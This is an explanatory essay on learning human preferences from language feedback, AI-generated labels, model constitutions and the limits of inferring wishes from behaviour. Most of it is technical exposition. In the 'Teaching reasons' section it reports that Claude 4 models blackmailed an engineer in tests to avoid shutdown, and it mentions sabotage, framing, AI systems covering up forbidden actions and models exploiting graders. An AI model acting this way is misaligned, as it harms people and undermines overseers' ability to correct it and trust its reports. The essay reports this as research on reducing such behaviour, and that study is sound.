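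Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that measure, "always mention the notice period, and don't apologise" contains about 44 bits, as much as 120 comparisons at 0.36 bits each. This overestimates what the sentence teaches the model, since some of the bits only reflect her choice of words, and the model could have guessed that a tenant would want the notice period mentioned.

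### How feedback narrows the search

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out when a learner can learn from language feedback alone. The learner takes an action and receives text feedback on it, but never sees the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the task in enough detail to determine the reward for any action. A "hypothesis verifier" compares each hypothesis with the feedback and assigns a loss of 0 if the two are consistent and up to 1 if they aren't. The learner therefore still rules out hypotheses, but it uses text instead of labels to do so.

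They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but disagree about the next reward. While learning, their algorithm, HELiX, loses a total reward that grows with the square root of this dimension.

In their main example, the learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. Suppose the tenant's letter has five parts with ten ways to write each, and only one of the 100,000 possible letters is right.

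| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Most attempts needed to get the letter right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole letter is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which part is the first wrong one | S × L | 46 |
| The right version of the first wrong part | L | 6 |
| The whole correct letter | constant | 2 |

With the second kind of feedback, the learner tries versions of part one until the tenant complains about a later part instead. The learner can be wrong at most nine times per part, or 45 times in all.

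The drop from 100,000 to 46 is so large largely because the first kind of feedback reveals so little. A score that counted the correct parts would do about as well as naming the first mistake, and 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would also be enough. Words still have an advantage over good comparisons, but it is much smaller than the difference between the first two rows.

Xu and colleagues also assume that the learner understands the feedback, meaning that, on average, the true hypothesis fits what the person says at least as well as any rival does. Suppose a draft apologises for moving out early and for a broken window, and the tenant writes "don't apologise". If she meant only the apology for moving out, a chatbot that takes her literally will rule out the letter she wants, which still apologises for the window. A sentence can teach the chatbot more than a label can, so one misread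 sentence can also do far more damage than one wrong label.

### Training against a grader that learns from critiques

Even when the rule is clear, someone has to apply it to thousands of drafts during training. Ye and Benton used a copy of the model in training as a cheap grader, and an expert's written critiques to keep it accurate. They tested this on two tasks without an answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project. The expert was a larger Claude model that wrote a critique of each piece and then scored it out of 100.

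The basic loop runs as follows:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the model's outputs.
2. The researchers update the grader with this feedback, either by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
3. The model trains against the grader's scores.
4. Every so often, the expert scores some new outputs. If its scores have dropped, the model has over-optimised, meaning that it now exploits the grader's mistakes.
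5. Training stops, and the loop starts again with critiques of the new outputs.

(For the fine-tuned graders, which were harder to exploit, they updated at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a drop.)

As a yardstick, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took about 150,000 scored stories for Qwen3-8B. Direct training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured every other method by

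performance gap recovered = (gain from the method) / (gain from direct training)

| Grader | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | for checking only | 39% | for checking only |
| Prompted with guidance from critiques | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
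| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | more than in the row above |

The first row shows the results with written principles alone. The expert's instructions for stories described a taste, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and the grader received the same instructions. Qwen3-8B made little use of them. Haiku did better with the instructions for its own task, so a stronger model may get more out of written principles, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

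The prompts in the second row were mostly rubrics, which are lists of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. The expert model wrote each rubric after studying ten graded outputs. The rubrics were no better than the original instructions for Haiku. They helped Qwen3-8B, but nearly all the improvement came from the first round. Showing the grader a few of the expert's critiques as examples mostly failed, although giving it separate examples for each story prompt worked about as well as a rubric.

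Each rubric drew on only ten outputs, but the whole run for stories used about 3,000. Picking the best of 20 candidate rubrics took 800 graded stories, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. Most of the outputs were used to check whether the grader judged stories as the expert wanted, rather than to write the rubrics.

Fine-tuning needed more critiques at the start. Training on a small number made the grader agree with the expert less than before, so even the lightest version started with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 at each update. The researchers also couldn't collect all of this feedback in advance, because the expert has to see what the model writes once it has started to exploit the grader. When they retrained Qwen3-8B from scratch, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which was based only on stories written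 before training, did not.

The expert's written critiques made a large difference. Ye and Benton trained one grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. After every update, the story-writing model over-optimised against this grader within 200 training steps. Graders that learned from the critiques alone did as well as those that also had the scores. How the researchers chose outputs for the expert to critique mattered little by comparison, since two rubrics written from the same ten outputs differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average.

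Human experts would save less in hours than in samples. Reading a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes, and writing a detailed critique might take ten more. On those guesses, scoring 150,000 stories would take 10,000 hours and critiquing 7,500 would take 1,750, so a 20-fold saving in samples becomes roughly a sixfold saving in hours. Human experts would also tire and contradict one another more than a single Claude model does. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

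### Teaching reasons

The critiques in that experiment explained judgements to a grader. Anthropic has also tried training a model on the reasons for good behaviour. In the company's earlier tests, which put AI models in fictional situations where harming someone would help them reach a goal, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its results are averages over three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The size of each training set is given in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

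| Training data | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with replies that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 transcripts in the second row all show an assistant doing the right thing in a situation much like the tests, but training on them hardly helped. For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its replies, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed them before training. The assistant made the same decision in both sets, but in the third row's transcripts it usually explained its values instead of just ignoring the temptation.

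In the last row, a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake. This data is much less like the tests, but it matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. Its benefits also carried over better to a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall on that audit, while training on test-like situations brought no such improvement. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

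A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits the rule "don't harm people to get your way", but it also fits "don't take the bait in stories like this one". More refusals in similar stories would fit both rules too, so they can't show which one is intended. A stated reason can, because it specifies the rule. In emergent misalignment, narrow training spread too far, and here it spread too little, but in both cases the examples didn't determine which rule the model learned.

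The evidence that the reasons themselves reduced misbehaviour is weaker than it appears from the table. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, and in the last one it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no added training, so advice about dilemmas did little by itself. The rewriting may have added better reasons, better judgement or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

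Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. None of this material targeted blackmail, but together it cut the blackmail rate on one test from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as chat. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character.

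Claude generated and revised these examples, so people did not have to label them one by one. This approach is related to Constitutional AI. People still wrote the constitution and designed the process. The constitution is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, so the 3 million tokens of advice amount to more than 100 words of training text for each word of the constitution.

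A later statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

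Lindsey's account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly and warned that their tests couldn't rule out other failures. But Anthropic had used their methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Lindsey was writing more than six months after they published, so teaching reasons evidently hadn't solved the problem in practice. Lindsey's remark includes no failure rate, while the May results come from controlled comparisons. Those results are good evidence that explanations can help a model learn more from the same amount of training data, but they give little reason to expect that a model trained on explanations will behave well everywhere.

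### Rules, reasons and a few hard cases

OpenAI also combines rules with reasons in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision keeps firm safety boundaries and groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

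According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it can't determine which trade-offs to make between values, so even a capable model can't work out all the rules from "be helpful and safe". Someone has to choose those trade-offs, and a written rule lets other people see the choice and object to it.

The Spec also contains short examples, usually a good and a bad reply to a hard prompt near an important boundary. OpenAI includes only a few, chosen to be as informative as possible. This is close to a teaching set, with the written rule covering most cases and a few examples showing where it stops applying. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the revision often picks its examples badly, since many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI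 wants in difficult cases. He also finds that the Spec still consists mainly of rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage that limits how far a model should rely on its understanding of a person's reasons. If a user wants to send an angry email that they might regret on reflection, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. However well the chatbot understands the tenant's reasons for being blunt, it should still ask her before softening the letter.

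### What the documents cost to write

Documents like these replace many labels, but they take a lot of skilled work. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and many more from research, safety, policy, legal and other teams comment on it. When it introduced *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic credited many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models.

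OpenAI has to keep working on the Spec after writing it, because the Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within three months. OpenAI has built test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, partly to check whether models interpret them as intended. It also revises the text when users or staff find gaps, when its policies change and when models gain new abilities.

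Neither company has said how many hours this takes, and nobody seems to have published a measurement for a comparable document. If 50 people each spent 100 hours on one, that would be 5,000 hours, enough to make 300,000 comparisons at a minute each. That is more than four times as many as in the dataset from OpenAI's summaries project. A constitution may therefore take more human time than a large set of labels, but it covers far more situations, and developers can reuse it for the next model.

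The closest available measurement is of a later stage, the design of training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise training that would reduce failures such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same problems, and their best methods beat the researchers'. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Much of the work of turning a known standard into training may therefore soon need few human hours. But these failures already had public benchmarks, and the researchers' hours don't include the time people had spent deciding what counts as deception or flattery and writing tests for it.

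## AI-generated labels in place of human ones

An AI model can apply a written principle to thousands of drafts. In RLAIF, a language model compares the drafts, and the rest of the RLHF procedure stays the same. An AI judge costs pennies to run and is available at any hour, so if its labels were as good as the tenant's, the number of labels needed would no longer matter.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI comparisons to train a chatbot at Anthropic. They wanted it to avoid harm without collecting any human labels about harm, so they wrote 16 principles in plain English. One asks which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The training begins with self-correction:

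1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer according to a principle drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to fix the problem, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made four revisions.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

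The AI comparisons come next:

5. The model from step 4 writes two replies to each harmful prompt.
6. A judge model sees both replies and one of the principles, in the form of a multiple-choice question. The label records how much probability it gives to each reply.
7. A reward model learns from these labels and from human comparisons about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

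Recording the judge's probability for each reply worked much better than recording only which reply it preferred. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues corrected this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Even so, models trained for too long became harsh, or told nearly everyone who sent a harmful prompt that they were valued and cared for.

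Crowdworkers judged the finished models less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm. The comparison was a little unfair to the human labels, because they reflected a standard that the researchers had since abandoned. In the earlier project that produced those labels, workers had picked the less harmful reply, which was often an evasive one. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies in which the model explained its objections. AI labels do have an advantage here, because a developer who changes a principle can relabel everything without hiring anyone.

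The project still used a lot of human work:

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | 0 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

At a minute each, the helpfulness comparisons alone would take about 2,250 hours.

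### A direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI labels could replace human ones entirely. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 once on human comparisons and once on comparisons by the largest version, using pairs of replies from the same datasets both times. People then ranked the new models' summaries and helpful replies against those of the model before reinforcement learning, and separately rated whether replies to sensitive prompts were harmless.

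| Measure | Before | With human labels | With AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the earlier model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the earlier model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they had no significant preference between them on summaries or helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents.

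The AI labels produced equally good models, even though reward models trained on them predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, a reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of new human choices, while one trained on AI labels predicted 74.2%. On helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Some of the gap may come from habits of the particular labelers, which the human-trained reward model could learn because its training and test labels came from the same dataset. Those habits wouldn't matter to the people who rated the finished models.

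Lee and colleagues also report that the judge matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% at which people agree with one another. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeler had a strong preference. People also agree more often on such pairs, so the judge was probably less reliable than a typical labeler.

### Whether the judging or the stronger model helps

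In that experiment, the judge was much larger than the model it trained, so some of the improvement could come from the larger model's abilities. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common method that also relies on a stronger judge. Developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it using comparisons by the stronger GPT-4. The comparisons raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models.

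Sharma and colleagues then skipped the comparisons and had each model imitate answers written by GPT-4. These models did as well as or better than those trained on GPT-4's comparisons, although GPT-4 also did the scoring. When GPT-4 wrote the answers for the imitation step of the full recipe, adding its comparisons helped little or not at all. A likely reason is that comparisons can only reinforce the replies they contain, and in the original recipe none of those replies came from GPT-4.

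The same argument doesn't apply to human labels, because people find it easier to choose between two letters than to write one. A language model may use more computing power to read two long letters than to write one.

However, the judge doesn't always need to be stronger than the model it trains. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the model in training, and people preferred the new model's summaries to the earlier model's 68% of the time. For helpfulness, they used no reward model and instead had a model score its own replies from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the new version 66% of the time. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that feedback from a model with 125 million parameters worked about as well as human feedback, and sometimes better, for models 10 to 100 times as large.

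In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the AI judge from the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o score replies from much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired replies from two small Qwen models and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's reply as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 across 11 standard benchmarks, although neither small model was better than the one being trained.

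They explain this by proposing that a model learns from the difference between two replies, so the preferred reply doesn't have to be good. In one test, they took a model that put about six bold headings in each reply and trained it to prefer replies with three headings to replies with two. It then produced 81 headings per reply, making almost every word a heading. When they trained it to imitate the three-heading replies instead, the number fell to about four.

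If the replies differ in general competence, this method can improve a model with little human effort. It would be riskier for teaching a model the tenant's taste. If the slightly blunter letter won in every pair, the chatbot could become far ruder than any letter she approved. As with Melikidze and colleagues' pairs of replies from a large and a small model, success without a judge is weak evidence about value learning.

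### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can afford far more AI labels than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful replies and to summarise posts.

The human comparisons came from existing datasets, at an assumed price of $1.30 each, based on what crowdworkers had cost in an earlier project. For the AI comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters invented the conversations and posts and wrote two replies to each. Qwen-3-32B then compared each pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided the label. A finished pair cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries.

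| Budget | Human comparisons | AI pairs for helpfulness | AI pairs for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested alone | not tested alone |

Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then trained on the comparisons with DPO. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored each model by how often its reply beat a reference reply on 2,048 new prompts.

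Most of the improvement in helpfulness from the AI data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Gains then levelled off, and more data could make a model worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, had little effect on the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best AI result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

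On summaries, training on human data never worked as well as training on AI data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with AI data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and returned to its starting level only after about 6,000.

Training on another human dataset made all three models less helpful. Its labels came from Reddit comment scores, which depend on humor and timing as well as helpfulness.

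AI data's advantage on helpfulness comes from its lower price. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human comparisons beat every amount of AI data, even amounts nearly ten times as large, so the human data was better per comparison. On summaries, the AI data seems to have been both cheaper and better per comparison, since most of its benefit came from the first $100. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the AI data also had different prompts and replies, and any of these differences could have helped or hurt.

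Splitting the budget between human and AI labels didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on AI data, and on average no mixture beat the better source alone. At 95%, the budget buys 9,500 human comparisons and about 64,000 AI pairs for helpfulness, so human labels are still a small minority. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding AI labels to a full set of human ones.

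Banerjee and colleagues relied on an AI judge for all their results. Developers first used such judges to label training data, but the judges soon became a standard way to evaluate models too, according to Lambert's textbook. To check their judge, two of the Banerjee paper's authors labeled 50 of the comparisons for each task.

| Who is compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
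|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| Person 1 and the AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Person 2 and the AI judge | 76% | 66% |
| The AI judge and a second AI judge (larger sample) | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other. This is weak support on summaries, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The people's agreement rates also each have a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, because they come from only 50 comparisons.

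### Why more labels don't correct a bias

If the judge's mistakes are random and independent, more labels will fix them. If it picks the wrong letter 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of 31 attempts will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But more votes won't correct a mistake that the judge makes on every attempt.

Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on helpfulness data, $1,053 of it on collecting 32 votes per pair. On average, 92% of the votes for a pair agreed with the majority, so the labels were stable, but the judge could still be consistently wrong. When Lee and colleagues averaged several lines of reasoning from a single judge, using 16 matched human choices no better than using 4, and both did worse than the judge's single most likely answer.

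The same problem arises when the labels cover many different pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often the tenant would prefer a letter with an apology to one without. Her true rate is 40%, but the judge, which likes good manners, picks the apology 55% of the time. If b is the labeler's bias and p is the rate at which the labeler picks the apology, the typical error of an estimate from n labels is

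√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

| Labels | Typical error with the judge | Typical error with the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.7 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 15.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 10,000 | 15.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 points | 0.05 points |

More labels shrink only the second term. For this question, 11 labels from the tenant give a more accurate answer than a million from the judge. If the judge's bias were 5 points, its labels could replace up to 96 of hers, and if it were 1 point, up to 2,400. A judge with a small bias can therefore save a lot of human time, but knowing how much requires measuring that bias.

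Developers can cancel some biases without human feedback. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two replies in each pair, their largest AI judge still preferred the same position in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. They showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns most of these cases into near-ties. This works because they know the order shouldn't matter. Developers can't cancel a bias toward apologies the same way, because an apology sometimes does make a letter better.

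Reward hacking can also magnify a small bias. If a judge slightly prefers polite letters, a chatbot trained with that judge may apologise in every paragraph.

### Auditing a judge with 400 human checks

Finding out how often a judge is wrong takes far fewer human labels than replacing it. Suppose a developer draws 400 pairs at random from those the judge has labelled, and the tenant chooses between the replies without seeing its answers. If she disagrees with 80 of them, the estimated error rate is 20%. The 95% margin of error is

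1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 3.9 percentage points

The margin of error is widest, at 4.9 percentage points, when the judge is wrong half the time, so 400 checks are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 5 points, whether the judge has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million.

| Human checks | Largest margin of error | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 1.7 hours |
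| 400 | 4.9 points | 6.7 hours |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points | 42 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 167 hours |

This treats the tenant's answers as correct. If each pair has one right answer and she misses it 16% of the time, independently of the judge, some of the disagreements are her mistakes. A disagreement rate of 25% would mean that the judge is wrong about 13% of the time, give or take about 6 points.

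The developer should also check which way the disagreements go, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show this. If the judge's 80 errors were random, it should have chosen the more apologetic letter in about half of them. If it did so in 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation. In Banerjee and colleagues' summary test, random errors by the judge would make the 13-point gap between Llama's two versions look smaller than it was, but a preference by the judge for AI-written summaries could have created the gap. Distinguishing these possibilities would require separate human checks on the model trained with human data and the model trained with AI data.

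Random checks also miss rare cases. If one pair in a thousand involves a request for the tenant's address, there is a 33% chance that 400 random pairs will include at least one. The developer has to search for such pairs and audit them as a group. Even if the judge labels 400 of these address-request pairs correctly, its error rate on them could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

The audit can correct the judge as well as measure it. Liu and colleagues treat an AI label as a stand-in for the probability that a person would choose a reply, and identify its bias as a central problem. For a simple average, the correction is easy:

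1. The judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the apology 55% of the time.
2. On the 400 audited pairs, it picks the apology 15 points more often than the tenant does.
3. The corrected estimate of her rate is 55 − 15 = 40%.

The correction removes the bias, but its accuracy depends on how often the AI judge and the human disagree. At a disagreement rate of 20%, the 400 checks and the 100,000 AI labels together are as accurate as about 540 human labels alone. If the judge disagreed with her on only 5% of pairs and had no overall bias, the equivalent would be about 1,900 human labels. AI labels therefore make each human label more informative, and the gain is larger when the judge is better.

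### Sending only some pairs to people

Rather than check pairs at random, a developer can send people the ones that the judge probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find them:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, guided by a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
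3. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was given. Pairs near the bottom don't fit the pattern that the reward model found in the rest.
4. The system reverses the labels that conflict most with the pattern, without asking anyone.
5. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels that seemed safe, and the process repeats.

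Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that the corrected labels were about as accurate as fully human ones but needed 6–7% of the human labelling. Models trained on the corrected data did better than models trained on all the human labels.

For a dataset of 90,000 pairs, 6–7% is about 6,000 human labels. At a minute each, these take 100 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for labeling every pair. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because people label the difficult pairs. If these take twice as long as the average pair, the saving falls from about 15-fold to about 8-fold.

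The ranking also explains why human labels can help here even though they added nothing in the mixing experiments. Those experiments combined human and AI labels without regard to where the AI was wrong, so most of the human labels probably repeated correct AI labels.

But like active learning, the method misses confident mistakes. If the language model always prefers an apology, those wrong labels fit the pattern and end up at the top of the ranking. If a few labels happen to match the tenant's real taste, step 4 may even reverse them.

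Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues guard against this by having the user check a small sample from the top of the ranking before the main process starts. If the labels look wrong, the user can rewrite the principles. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which for 90,000 pairs means fewer than 90. Checking it would reveal a judge that misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a bias that affects one pair in a hundred. A random audit can catch such a bias, so a developer who has people check mostly doubtful pairs still needs them to check some of the confident ones.

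### The human work behind an AI label

The one-cent price of a label covers computing time, but not the human work that made the AI judge usable. Lee and colleagues tested prompts for their judge on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labelled, and used the prompts whose labels best matched the human ones. Their most detailed prompt resembled the instructions that human labellers get. Their summarisation model had first learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote.

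Banerjee and colleagues' AI data depends on people in similar ways. The researchers gave the model that invented the conversations a conversation from Anthropic's human dataset as an example of style, and they filtered its output to match the lengths in the human data. The small Qwen models that replaced the judge in Geng and colleagues' recipe had already been trained to follow instructions. Every judge also learned what a good reply looks like from text that people wrote.

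People need to do most of this work only once. If an AI judge took 10,000 hours of human feedback to build and then labels a billion pairs, that is less than a twentieth of a second of human time per label. For anything that people broadly agree on, such as whether a summary is accurate, developers can reuse the judge until the human time per label is negligible.

AI-generated labels can't do the same for what is particular to one person. Suppose the judge knows nothing about the tenant except one sentence from her, "always mention the notice period, and don't apologise". By the earlier estimate, that sentence contains about 44 bits. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a message can't add information about its source. However many labels the judge produces from the sentence, together they contain at most those 44 bits about what sets her apart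 from other people. The labels are still valuable because they help the model use those bits, as with Ye and Benton's graders, where an expert's critiques guided many thousands of scores.

The sentence doesn't mention her brother. If a thousand of the training pairs involve a brother asking for a new address, the judge will still label all of them by predicting what most people want. The model will then learn a confident answer even though nobody has asked her about this case.

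## Ambiguity, disagreement and checking

Suppose someone does ask the tenant whether her brother can have the address. It's late and she is tired, and she says yes, although she refused him that morning. The chatbot now has its label, but it still has to determine whether her answer shows what she wants or only what she does when she is tired. Better examples of her behaviour can't settle that, because they don't show how her behaviour relates to her wishes.

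### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns it into behaviour, including all her biases and bad habits. Together they produce her policy π:

p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly. It can predict what she will do in every situation, so watching her for longer teaches it nothing. Suppose that the tenant always refuses her brother in the morning and always gives in at night. At least five pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

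| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To keep the address from him | Well in the morning, badly at night |
| To let him have it | Badly in the morning, well at night |
| To refuse in the morning and agree at night | Always well |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |
| To agree in the morning and refuse at night | Always as badly as possible |

The chatbot should protect her from her late-night self if the first row is right, but send him the address at breakfast if the second is. The robot in the garden without a pond could learn about ponds from a second garden, but no new environment would show which row is right, because each explanation can account for whatever she does there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the chatbot does, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the chatbot loses at least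 half as much as the worst possible conduct could.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Here, "simple" means having a short description, measured by the Kolmogorov complexity K. Any pair that fits her behaviour also gives a way to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. So, for some small constant c,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The fixed-habit explanation needs only a program for her behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward:

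K(habit, no reward) ≤ K(π) + c

The explanation "She wants nothing" is therefore always within a few bits of the shortest one. If the sensible explanation is just 20 bits longer, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit assigns it a probability about a million times lower.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. That explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The choice between the first two rows doesn't depend on that conjecture, because the second row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which takes very little extra code. One might still be a few bits shorter, but that difference would come from the programming language rather than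 from anything about her.

### The assumption that settles it

If we also assume that the tenant decides better when she is rested, only the first row is left. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as a good decision, and no observation of her can establish it. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem. If she says at breakfast that she regrets giving in, that statement is also behaviour, and the chatbot has to assume that her regrets are a better guide than her late-night answers.

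RLHF already makes an assumption of this kind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people are always more likely to choose the option with the higher reward, which rules out every row in which she reliably picks the worse option, including the first. This removes the ambiguity, but it wrongly treats her regular lapse as a preference. A learner that takes the time of day into account will infer that she wants her brother to have the address at night, while one that ignores it will infer from her refusing half the time that she hardly cares.

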